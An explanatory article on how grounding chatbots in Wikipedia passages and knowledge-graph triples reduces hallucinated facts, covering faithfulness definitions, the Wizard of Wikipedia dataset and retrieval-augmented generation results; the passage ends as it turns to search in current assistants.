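# Grounding chatbots in Wikipedia and knowledge graphs to prevent invented facts

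## What is an invented fact, and what does it mean to ground a reply?

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict which words come next from a very large body of text. Chatbots built on such models write fluently about almost anything, but they sometimes state things that no source supports, which researchers call hallucinations. One defence is grounding, in which the developer gives the model an outside source, or a way to look one up, and makes it base its reply on what that source contains. The source may be a few passages of Wikipedia or a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things.

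*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a short exchange about Roald Dahl. One speaker asks whether the other knows the book *The Witches*. The other replies that Dahl wrote it and *The Champion of the World*. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that the researchers had further trained on such conversations, then produces the next line: yes, he did, and he also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*.

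H. G. Wells wrote both. The reply's grammar and tone don't reveal the mistake, and the model could have used a fact that was in its input, that Dahl wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

### Why a fluent reply can be false

After the words "He also wrote", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, and repeats the process. Training has raised the probability of words that followed similar text, so the title of a well-known English novel is a very likely continuation here, whether or not it is correct. Unless the input shows which title is correct, the model has to rely on parametric memory, which is whatever its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) have kept of the training text.

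Sometimes a language model has retained no useful information about what it is asked. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The same team proved that errors of this sort follow from the training objective even when the training text contains no falsehoods. Their argument, in the version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turns the writer into a judge. Take a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random plausible errors, and count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts the mixture badly must also write badly:

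error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the chosen threshold, which ordinary training keeps small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small too. If the date never appeared in the training text, no method of sorting valid statements from erroneous ones can pick it out, and the bound implies that the model will make errors. The team also derives a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

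Later stages of training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give that answer no marks, so a model can score higher by guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* correctly concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. However, abstaining leaves the user without an answer.

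The birthday argument does not fit the Dahl example especially well, since lists of Dahl's books are all over the web. Model size is probably part of the explanation there. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or less than 700 megabytes for the largest model tested, which had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of the results. Accuracy rose along an S-shaped curve with the logarithms of model size and of the number of works published on the topic. These two quantities alone explained 60% of the variation among the 16 models in the main analysis.

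Making models larger solves only part of the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, they showed the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing name. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. To test recall, they asked questions without that text, in different wordings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). When the two models answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

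Grounding a reply in a source can supply a fact that the model never stored. It can also reduce the need for the model to recall facts from memory, which often fails. Models are good at reading information in their input. In *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built from artificial environments that are less messy than real documents, frontier models made almost no errors about information they observed directly but still made errors of memory.

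### Faithful is not the same as factual

A reply is faithful if the supplied source supports it, and factual if it is true. People use "hallucination" for a failure of either kind. A reply can be faithful but false because the source is wrong, or true even though the source doesn't support it.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the document says the games took place, "Mars" is a faithful answer even though it is false, and the true answer, "Paris", is unfaithful. The table shows this case alongside the Dahl exchange, where the source is assumed to contain only the fact that Dahl wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

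| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: the source supports it | Dahl wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* | The 2024 Olympics took place on Mars (the document states this) |
| Unfaithful: the source does not support it | Dahl wrote *The BFG* (true, but the source mentions only *Charlie*) | Dahl wrote *The Time Machine* |

Successful grounding moves replies from the bottom row to the top. Whether they end up in the left or right column depends on the quality of the source.

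Researchers in different fields can therefore disagree about whether the same reply is a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every test state which reference decides what is true, which part of it the model can see, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. A claim that the reference does not settle then counts as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination. Work on grounded chatbots is usually stricter. Dziri and colleagues, for example, count any unsupported factual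 sentence as a hallucination.

### Adding to the source and misstating it

An unfaithful reply contains either an extrinsic hallucination, which adds material that the source does not contain, or an intrinsic hallucination, which misstates material that the source does contain. The Wells novels are extrinsic hallucinations because neither title appeared in the facts that GPT-2 received.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found both kinds in machine summaries of a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system called Khan a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because it wrongly connects a person and an office that both appear in the article. Another called the candidate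 "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic. A third dated the election to 2016, which is correct but also extrinsic because the article gives no year.

Maynez and colleagues thought a system should be free to add true information that isn't in the source, at least in summaries, where background knowledge can help the reader. The best argument against this is their own finding that more than 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. Those systems date from 2020 or earlier, and current models know much more, but a reader who has only the source still can't tell which additions are true.

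Researchers define these terms differently. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination "extrinsic" when it is inconsistent with the training data. By that definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for any confident, plausible falsehood, regardless of the training data. The definition used affects the rates that studies report. Studies of grounding normally judge a reply against the source in the model's input.

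### A definition of faithfulness

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, a collection of conversations which annotators edited to keep them within their sources, state the requirement formally. Let K be the knowledge supplied for a turn of the conversation and u the reply. Then u is faithful to K if and only if

Γ ⊨ u for some non-empty Γ ⊆ K

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". In words, there is a set of one or more supplied facts such that, if they are all true, the reply must also be true. The reply need not use every supplied fact.

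Under this definition, the whole reply has to follow from K. "Dahl wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and *The Time Machine*" fails, although half of it is fully supported. But K does not have to be true, and the reply does not have to answer the question. If a user asks where Dahl was born and the chatbot replies that *Charlie* is a fantasy, the reply is faithful as long as K includes the book's genre.

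Entailment is also hard for a person to judge directly. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a plainer test, which asks whether one could reasonably say "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. They apply it to a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the system's second reply is that "he was 25 years old". That sentence can't be judged without its context, so the judge first spells out that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date, November 1968, but not his age at the time. The reply still passes because his age follows from the dates by simple arithmetic. Careful judges can differ on how much inference and common knowledge to allow. Rashkin and colleagues treat the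 reliability of the source as a separate question that needs its own measure.

### Passages and triples

The test works for a source of either kind. A passage states a fact in ordinary prose:

*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* is a children's novel by Roald Dahl.

A knowledge graph stores the same fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object:

(*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, written by, Roald Dahl)

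Each subject or object is a point in the network, and each relation is a link with a direction. If a model turns "Becca Fitzpatrick wrote *Crescendo*" into "*Crescendo* wrote Becca Fitzpatrick", it has used the right names but reversed the relation, which is an intrinsic hallucination.

Triples that share an entity form a path. GPT-2 also received the triple (*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, has genre, Fantasy), so a two-link path runs from Roald Dahl through the book to Fantasy. The k-hop subgraph around an entity is everything within k links of it. Dahl's 1-hop subgraph includes his books, and his 2-hop subgraph also includes their genres. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri and colleagues define a hallucination as a factual sentence that no valid path in the k-hop subgraph supports.

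Whether a reply is faithful therefore depends on how much of the graph it is checked against. The graph contains (*The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl), but GPT-2 did not receive this triple. A reply that mentioned *The BFG* would be unfaithful to the two triples GPT-2 did receive but faithful to the 1-hop subgraph. A reply that connected Dahl with fantasy would be faithful only if the second hop were included.

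Triples are easier than prose for a program to search and compare, but they lose context. The same graph lists *You Only Live Twice* as written by Dahl, who wrote the screenplay of the 1967 film, while Ian Fleming wrote the novel. An encyclopedia sentence would normally make that clear, but a chatbot given only the relation "written by" could credit Dahl with the book. Prose can require the reader to work out who a pronoun refers to, as in the Harrison passage, where the sentence about the album begins with "His".

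### Find, select, write, check

A grounded system, whichever kind of source it uses, has up to four jobs to do, and each can go wrong.

A grounded chatbot first finds candidate sources, by searching a collection of documents or by collecting the triples near an entity mentioned in the conversation. *Retrieval-augmented generation* is the usual name for a system that searches documents and writes with the results in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) describes the collection as a second, non-parametric memory beside the model's weights, which people can inspect, and replace when the world changes. The search may miss the right page, or return a page about the film of *The Witches* when the user means the book. The collection may also lack the fact or have it wrong.

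Next the system selects what to use. A search can return dozens of passages, and the graph contains many triples connected to Dahl. If the system picks the genre of *Charlie* when the user wants another title, the reply can be faithful to its source but useless to the user.

The model then writes the reply. In the Dahl exchange, the error occurred at this step. The first two jobs had gone well, because the input contained a suitable book. But a model still draws on its parametric memory when it has a source. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has a text about the 2024 Paris Olympics in its input and still favours "Tokyo", the answer it learned in training.

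Last, some systems check the draft against the source, often using a critic, which is a classifier trained to flag unsupported words or replies. A critic can miss an invented title or reject a correct one. Even a perfect critic checks the reply only against the source it is given, so with the document about Mars, it would approve "Mars" and reject "Paris".

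## How does Wizard of Wikipedia tie a chatbot to an encyclopedia?

In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) at Facebook's AI research laboratory built a chatbot that does the first three of these jobs. It finds Wikipedia articles, selects one sentence from them and writes a reply from that sentence, but it doesn't check the draft. Most chatbots of the time learned to turn one line of dialogue into the next and relied on parametric memory for any facts, which the team calls "generate and hope". To train a better chatbot, the team first needed conversations that recorded which source a speaker was using, and no large public collection of these existed.

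### Collecting the conversations

Wizard of Wikipedia paired online workers to chat by text about a topic that one of them chose. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner, and the other, the wizard, played an expert. Before each of the wizard's replies, a search program showed the wizard paragraphs from Wikipedia that the apprentice could not see. The wizard clicked the sentence most relevant to the reply they planned, or "no sentence used", and then typed the reply. Wizards chose "no sentence used" 6.2% of the time.

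In one sample conversation, the apprentice works as a lifeguard. One of the sentences on the wizard's screen is about lifeguard services that also carry out mountain rescues, and the wizard replies that they've heard lifeguards in some places help with such emergencies. Wizards were instructed to reply this way, using the text to write something relevant and, if possible, fun, rather than parroting it.

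The sentence a wizard clicks on is the gold knowledge snippet for that turn. A knowledge snippet is a short passage on which one reply is based, and "gold" means that a human annotator chose or wrote it. The wizard's reply is the gold reply. Each turn therefore gives a model one example of choosing a source and one of writing from it.

However, the instructions did not confine wizards to what the sentence states. The wizard in the lifeguard chat also mentions having been around beaches and not being a strong swimmer, which no encyclopedia could support. In another sample, according to Wikipedia, cooks make bacon ice cream by adding bacon to egg custard and freezing the mixture, but the wizard writes that they add bacon and egg custard "to the freezing mixture". A model that learns to imitate wizards will also learn to add personal claims and misstate its source. A later audit of the dataset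 found many unsupported replies.

The dataset has 22,311 conversations with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics, including commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. The team trained its models on 18,430 conversations and split the test set in two. The "seen" half has 965 new conversations on 533 topics that also occur in the training set, and the "unseen" half has 968 conversations on 58 topics that do not. Unseen topics are the better test of grounding, because the knowledge stored in a model's parameters helps less there.

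Two similar datasets date from about the same time. *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) presents CMU-DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations about 30 films. In about half of them, only one speaker had the Wikipedia text and was told not to use any outside knowledge. *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) presents about 11,000 conversations on eight broad topics. Neither speaker had a fixed role, and the source material combined Wikipedia with Washington Post articles and fun facts from Reddit.

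### From 5.4 million articles to one sentence

The chatbot takes over the wizard's role. If the topic is showers and the user has just said they want a showerhead with more pressure, the system runs up to three searches of Wikipedia, one for the topic and one for each of the last two turns. Separate searches worked better than one combined search, probably because consecutive turns can be about different things.

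The search program uses no machine learning. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) introduced it as the first half of a question-answering system. The program represents every article and query as a list of weighted words. A word weighs more if it appears often in the article and less if many other articles contain it, so "showerhead" counts for far more than "better". The lists also include pairs of neighbouring words, so "ice cream" can match as a phrase. The program ranks the articles by how well their weights match those of the query.

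For each query, the chatbot keeps only the first paragraph of each of the top seven articles. This makes the next step manageable, but the model never receives facts from further down the page. Matching words can also miss an article that expresses the same idea in different words, and later systems replaced word matching with a search method learned by neural networks.

Next the system splits the paragraphs into sentences, which leaves about 61 candidates per turn. It puts the article's title in front of each, since a sentence taken out of its paragraph may not name its subject. A Transformer, the type of neural network on which today's language models run, converts the conversation and each candidate into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The system scores each candidate by multiplying its vector with that of the conversation, and turns the scores into probabilities:

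p(mᵢ | x) = exp(mᵢ · x) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ · x)

Here x is the vector for the conversation, mᵢ is the vector for candidate i, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Researchers call this operation attention. A candidate gets a high probability if its vector points in a similar direction to the conversation's, and the system picks the candidate with the highest probability.

To write the reply, the system joins the full encoding of the selected sentence to the encoding of the conversation and passes both to a second Transformer, which generates the reply piece by piece and can attend to any part of the sentence or conversation at each step. The pieces are often fragments of words, which makes it easier to copy a rare name from Wikipedia. Dinan and colleagues call the whole design a Transformer Memory Network.

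### Learning to choose and to write

The team built two versions. In the end-to-end version, a single network learns both to choose and to write, by reducing a weighted sum of two errors:

L = (1 − λ) L_NLL + λ L_knowledge

L_NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the wizard's actual reply, and L_knowledge is the same quantity for the sentence the wizard clicked on. If the model gives that sentence a probability of 25%, L_knowledge is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50%, it falls to 0.69. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the choice of sentence matters compared with the wording of the reply.

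With λ at zero, the model must learn which sentences are useful from the wizards' replies alone, and it picked the same sentence as the wizard on 13.4% of turns about seen topics. Adding the second term raised this to 21.1%, and the model's replies also came closer to the wizards' own.

The two-stage version uses one network to choose a Wikipedia sentence and another to write the reply, so the team could give the selector extra training, first on Reddit conversations and then on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. But the writer depends on the sentence the selector passes to it, which may be a poor one. To address this, the team used knowledge dropout, which hides the sentence on a fraction of the training turns so that the writer learns to reply without one. This made the model better at predicting the wizards' replies, although the word overlap between its replies and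 theirs hardly changed. One possible drawback is that knowledge dropout trains the writer to reply from parametric memory, which grounding is meant to prevent.

### Agreeing with the wizard a quarter of the time

The best selectors chose the same sentence as the wizard about a quarter of the time. They scored 25.5% on seen topics with both kinds of extra training, and 23.7% on unseen topics with Reddit training alone. Random choice scores under 3%, and choosing by word overlap scores 6–8%. Training on Reddit mattered most for unseen topics. Without it, the same kind of network scored 22.5% on seen topics but only 12.2% on unseen ones.

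People do worse than one in four at this task. Kim, Ahn and Kim (2020), in *Sequential Latent Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, asked annotators to guess which sentences the wizard had used in 20 of the conversations. The annotators were right 17.1% of the time, and 83.7% of the time when they could also see the wizard's reply, so the labels are mostly sound. Guessing without the reply is hard because many sentences would be suitable. A direct question may have only one suitable source, but apprentices asked questions in just 13.9% of their turns, and after a remark like "I love ice cream" almost any fact about ice cream can keep the chat going.

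The selection score therefore measures how well a model predicts one person's choice. It counts every sentence except the wizard's as wrong. Some of the other three quarters of the model's choices may therefore be good, but the score doesn't show how many.

Later selectors improved modestly on these figures. *Generative Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogues* (Sun, Ren and Ren, 2023) reached 34.2% on seen topics and 36.6% on unseen ones. Its model reads the sentences of a passage together and in order, whereas the 2018 system encoded each one separately. This helps with fragments such as "This work led to their", which make no sense without the surrounding sentences. The model first selects a single passage, and it chose the right one about three quarters of the time. Most of the remaining difficulty is in choosing the right sentence within that passage.

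Researchers still use the dataset with large language models. *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?* (2024) drops the rule of one sentence per turn. Its prompt lists the retrieved sentences and allows the model to use any number of them, including none. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the conversations to test a chat version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

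### How much the right sentence helps

Dinan and colleagues scored the models' replies with F1, a measure of how much their wording overlaps with the wizards' replies. F1 combines the share of the model's words that appear in the wizard's reply with the share of the wizard's words that appear in the model's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team tested each system twice, once with the sentence the system had picked itself ("predicted" knowledge) and once with the sentence the wizard had picked ("gold" knowledge).

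| System | Sentence it writes from | F1, seen topics | F1, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without Wikipedia | none | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| End-to-end | predicted | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Two-stage with knowledge dropout | predicted | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| End-to-end | gold | 35.5 | 32.2 |
| Two-stage with knowledge dropout | gold | 30.6 | 28.0 |

Giving the end-to-end model the sentence the wizard used raises its score on seen topics from 16.9 to 35.5. This is good evidence that the model uses the sentence. It is much weaker evidence that the replies are better, because the wizard wrote the gold reply from that same sentence, so a model that copies words from it will match the gold reply more closely almost automatically.

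The benefit of Wikipedia is much less clear when the models pick their own sentences. On seen topics, the end-to-end version scores lower than a model that reads no Wikipedia, and on unseen topics it leads by only 0.4 points, although Dinan and colleagues write that both versions outperform the Transformer without knowledge. The public copy that the team later retrained from scratch has the same problem, scoring 17.2 on seen topics according to the project's web page, ParlAI's *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The two-stage version is better evidence for grounding because it leads by 3.3 points on unseen topics, where what the model memorized in training should help least, and by only 1.1 points on seen ones.

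The measure partly explains the small differences, since it gives a low score to a good reply that uses a different fact from the wizard's. It also can't detect falsehoods. In one conversation the wizard writes of armadillos: "Yes, they are most commonly found in North, Central, and South America". If the last word were "Africa", the reply would be false, but 11 of its 12 words would still match, for an F1 of 92. The true reply "Texas has plenty of them" would score zero because it shares no words with the wizard's.

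### Liked, but not fact-checked

The team also had 464 workers talk to the systems in 546 short conversations and rate, from 1 to 5, how much they liked each conversation. The trial included a simpler system that picks a complete reply from the training conversations instead of writing its own. To roughly gauge how much knowledge each speaker showed, the team measured the F1 overlap between the speaker's lines and the first ten sentences of the topic's Wikipedia page.

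| Conversation partner | Rating, seen | Rating, unseen | Wikipedia overlap, seen | Wikipedia overlap, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, without Wikipedia on screen | 4.13 | 4.34 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Picks a reply, no knowledge | 3.33 | 3.12 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| Picks a reply, with knowledge | 3.43 | 3.14 | 23.4 | 16.3 |
| Writes a reply, no knowledge | 2.11 | 2.54 | 15.3 | 10.1 |
| Writes a reply, with knowledge (two-stage) | 2.92 | 2.93 | 30.0 | 26.2 |

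Access to Wikipedia made the system that writes its own replies significantly more likeable. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020), a later overview of the group's work, reports that its ratings rose by 26%, averaged over seen and unseen topics. For the systems that pick a ready-made reply, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. All the systems were rated well below the human partners, whose messages overlapped little with Wikipedia, so people evidently enjoyed something other than encyclopedic content.

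Neither column of numbers measures whether the replies were true, or even whether the selected sentence supported them. One of the team's sample conversations, on the unseen topic of showers, shows why this matters. The user is looking for a showerhead with more water pressure. The two-stage model first replies that it loves "pressure-versed water". It then writes that the ancient Greeks were the first people to have showers, that the original showers were neither indoors nor man-made, and finally that "it is required manual transport of both fresh and waste water".

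The claim about the Greeks depends on what counts as a shower. They had plumbed showers, but before them wealthy Egyptians and Mesopotamians had rooms where servants poured water over them. The next statement is correct, since people first showered under waterfalls, but the model doesn't mention the waterfalls. The last statement is backwards, because carrying water by hand was the drawback of washing in a basin, and a waterfall spared people that work. The model seems to have copied a phrase from an encyclopedia and applied it to the wrong thing, and copying raises a word-overlap score even when the resulting statement is false. The model also never gives the user any advice about showerheads.

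Other samples go wrong at different steps. In a chat about Granny Smith apples, the two-stage model says people have grown "them" for thousands of years in Asia and Europe, which is true of apples in general but not of Granny Smiths, a nineteenth-century Australian variety. In a chat about dairy farming, it twice tells the user that the iPhone first came out in 2007, which is correct and which any article on the iPhone would support, but is irrelevant to the topic. The system that picks ready-made replies recommends Thrace, Crete and the Ionian Islands to someone who asks where to go in Ireland, because it can only reuse what people wrote in the training conversations.

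Dinan and colleagues noticed such errors when they read 20 conversations from each condition, and they marked "clear factual mistakes" in some of the samples they published. They concluded that the writing model with knowledge "generally produces accurate statements" but sometimes gets a date, name or word wrong. They did not publish an error rate, so the study doesn't show whether access to Wikipedia made false statements rarer.

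Asking people which speaker seems to know more doesn't settle the matter either. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) showed new judges pairs of the same chat logs on unseen topics and asked which speaker was more knowledgeable. The judges preferred the system that uses Wikipedia to pick replies over the human partner in 53% of comparisons, which is roughly even. This same system placed Crete in Ireland. The judges were reporting an impression, and a confident reply full of place names can make a good impression even when it gets the locations wrong.

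Later researchers added the missing checks. Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *Rome was built in 1776*, had annotators sort replies into those consistent with the supplied knowledge, those containing hallucinated knowledge, and unverifiable chitchat. They also adapted Wizard of Wikipedia into a training set for programs that detect inconsistent replies. These labels measure whether a reply is faithful to the supplied knowledge. To check whether replies were true, Sun and colleagues had three experts look up the content of 200 sampled test cases on Google.

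## How far does looking up text reduce invented facts?

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) reported the error rates missing from Wizard of Wikipedia, which researchers at the same laboratory had published three years earlier. People checked chatbots' replies for false statements and found far fewer from the chatbots that searched Wikipedia than from one that didn't. Most tests of current models also show a benefit, but its size depends heavily on the questions and on what the test counts as an error.

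### Searching by meaning

Instead of matching words, Shuster and colleagues used dense retrieval, which searches all of Wikipedia in the way that Wizard of Wikipedia chose among sentences, by comparing vectors. One network converts the conversation x into a vector q(x), another converts each passage z into a vector d(z), and the passage's score is the dot product of the two:

score(z) = q(x) · d(z)

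The score is the product of the two vectors' first numbers, plus the product of their second numbers, and so on. If q(x) is (2, 1), a passage with the vector (3, 0) scores 6 and a passage with the vector (0, 4) scores 4. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers.

The passage vectors don't depend on the conversation, so the system can compute all 21 million in advance and store them in an index for fast comparison. For each turn, it computes only the conversation's vector, q(x), finds the passages with the highest scores (usually five in this study) and turns the scores into probabilities, p(z | x), to weight the passages. The networks had already learned to match questions with Wikipedia passages. Training on conversations then adjusted the network that computes q(x) and left the passage vectors unchanged.

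### Writing from several passages at once

A system that writes from five passages instead of one sentence must combine them. Shuster and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, mostly with BART-Large, a language model with 400 million parameters.

RAG-Sequence works out how probable the whole reply would be if each passage were the only source, and then takes the weighted average:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) Π_l p(y_l | x, z, y_1 … y_(l−1))

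Here y is the reply, y_l is its l-th word, Π multiplies over the words and Σ adds over the passages. RAG-Token uses the same quantities but adds over the passages at every word:

p(y | x) ≈ Π_l Σ_z p(z | x) p(y_l | x, z, y_1 … y_(l−1))

This lets a reply take a name from one passage and a date from another, which is useful when no single passage has all the needed facts. But the reply can also combine facts that don't belong together.

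Suppose a user asks who was behind *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, and the search returns two passages. One is about Roald Dahl, born in 1916, and has a weight of 0.6. The other is about the illustrator Quentin Blake, born in 1932, and has a weight of 0.4. The reply will take the form "He was born in … and became an …". With the Dahl passage, the model gives "1916" a probability of 0.9. It gives "author" only 0.5, because the passage also mentions that Dahl was an airman and an intelligence officer. With the Blake passage, it gives "1932" and "illustrator" 0.9 each. (These numbers are invented for the example, and each passage gives the other man's details a probability of zero.)

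RAG-Token gives "1916" a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and "1932" a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so it writes "1916". For the occupation, "author" gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and "illustrator" gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so it writes "illustrator". The finished sentence is true of neither man. The formula uses the same passage weights at every word, so choosing Dahl's birth year doesn't increase the weight of Dahl's passage when the model reaches the occupation.

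| Reply | RAG-Token | RAG-Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1916, author (Dahl) | 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27 |
| Born in 1932, illustrator (Blake) | 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32 |
| Born in 1916, illustrator (neither) | 0.54 × 0.36 = 0.19 | 0 |

RAG-Sequence gives the mixed sentence a probability of zero because neither passage supports both halves. It gives the highest probability to the sentence about Blake, which is true of him, though he may not be the person the user meant.

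In Fusion-in-Decoder, the encoder reads each passage separately, together with the conversation, and the decoder, which writes the reply, can then attend to all the passages at once. This design does not use the weights p(z | x), so training the model to write does not improve the search. Shuster and colleagues therefore trained the search inside a RAG system first and then moved it into Fusion-in-Decoder, a combination they call FiD-RAG.

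### From 68% to under 10%

For each system, the team collected 100 replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations on unseen topics. Researchers from the team's own laboratory rated them. They saw the conversation, the wizard's reply, the sentence the wizard had used and, where the system had searched, the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the reply. They marked a reply as a hallucination if some of it was factually incorrect or an "admixture of ideas", so the ratings mainly measure truth rather than faithfulness. They could also answer "unclear".

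| System | Passages | Hallucination | Contains correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large without retrieval | none | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

In one conversation, the user asks for a favourite Elvis Presley song. Without retrieval, BART-Large names "Love Me Do", a Beatles song, and dates it to 1999. FiD-RAG names "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly adds that it came out in 1956 and reached number one in the United States.

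A fall of about 60 percentage points is far too large to be chance, even with 100 replies per system. The raters had a stake in the result and could probably tell which replies came from a system with retrieval, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The ranking of the retrieval systems is much less certain. RAG-Token's higher rate is consistent with Shuster and colleagues' interpretation that mixing passages word by word joins facts that don't belong together, but the 7-point gap between it and RAG-Sequence could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

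The share of replies that raters found engaging also fell, from 85.5% to 78.0% for FiD-RAG with five passages and to 71.2% for RAG-Sequence. Shuster and colleagues call the drops "slight", which understates a fall of 14 points. Another variant, which retrieves passages separately for different turns of the conversation, kept engagement at 85.0% but hallucinated in 21.0% of its replies.

### More passages, more errors

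Increasing the number of passages from 5 to 25 raised FiD-RAG's hallucination rate from 7.9% to 19.8%. Ordinary F1, which measures the overlap between the model's reply and the wizard's, would not have shown this. Shuster and colleagues therefore introduced Knowledge F1, which is calculated the same way but compares the model's reply with the gold knowledge snippet, the sentence the wizard was using.

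On validation conversations about seen topics, adding retrieval to BART-Large raised ordinary F1 only from 21.0 to 22.5, but raised Knowledge F1 from 17.7 to 26.0. Replacing dense retrieval with word matching lowered Knowledge F1 to 23.0, so searching by meaning contributed part of the gain. The wizards' replies score 35.9, while a model given the gold snippet scores 61.2 because it copies much more of the snippet than people do. A high score therefore suggests that a reply uses the source, but past a certain point it may just mean that the chatbot recites it.

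The next table gives scores on the same conversations as the number of passages grows.

| Passages | FiD-RAG, F1 | FiD-RAG, Knowledge F1 | RAG-Sequence, Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 28.5 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 22.9 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| 25 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 21.4 | 18.0 | 27.8 |
| 100 | 20.4 | 15.9 | not tested |

With 100 passages, FiD-RAG has a lower Knowledge F1 than BART-Large with none. RAG-Sequence's score hardly changes as passages are added, because it never combines passages within a reply and gives little weight to those that match the conversation poorly.

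Part of this fall may be harmless, since replies score low on Knowledge F1, as on F1, when they use facts other than the wizard's. But raters who judged the replies themselves also found more errors with 25 passages than with five, so at least some of the fall reflects worse replies. The extra passages match the conversation less well and give the model more names and dates to confuse.

Larger models didn't help in this study. Shuster and colleagues also replaced BART-Large with BlenderBot, a family of models trained on online discussions. Knowledge F1 was 23.9 for the version with 90 million parameters but 20.2 for the one with 3 billion. They suggest that the larger model relied more on its own fluency and less on the passages.

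Later systems added a checking step. WikiChat, which researchers at Stanford built in 2023, had a large language model draft a reply, kept only the claims that Wikipedia passages supported, and combined them with other facts it had retrieved.

### Switching search off in current models

In today's assistants, the model usually decides whether to search, writes the queries and can search again if the results are poor. Researchers can measure the effect of searching by running the same model with the search tool on and off.

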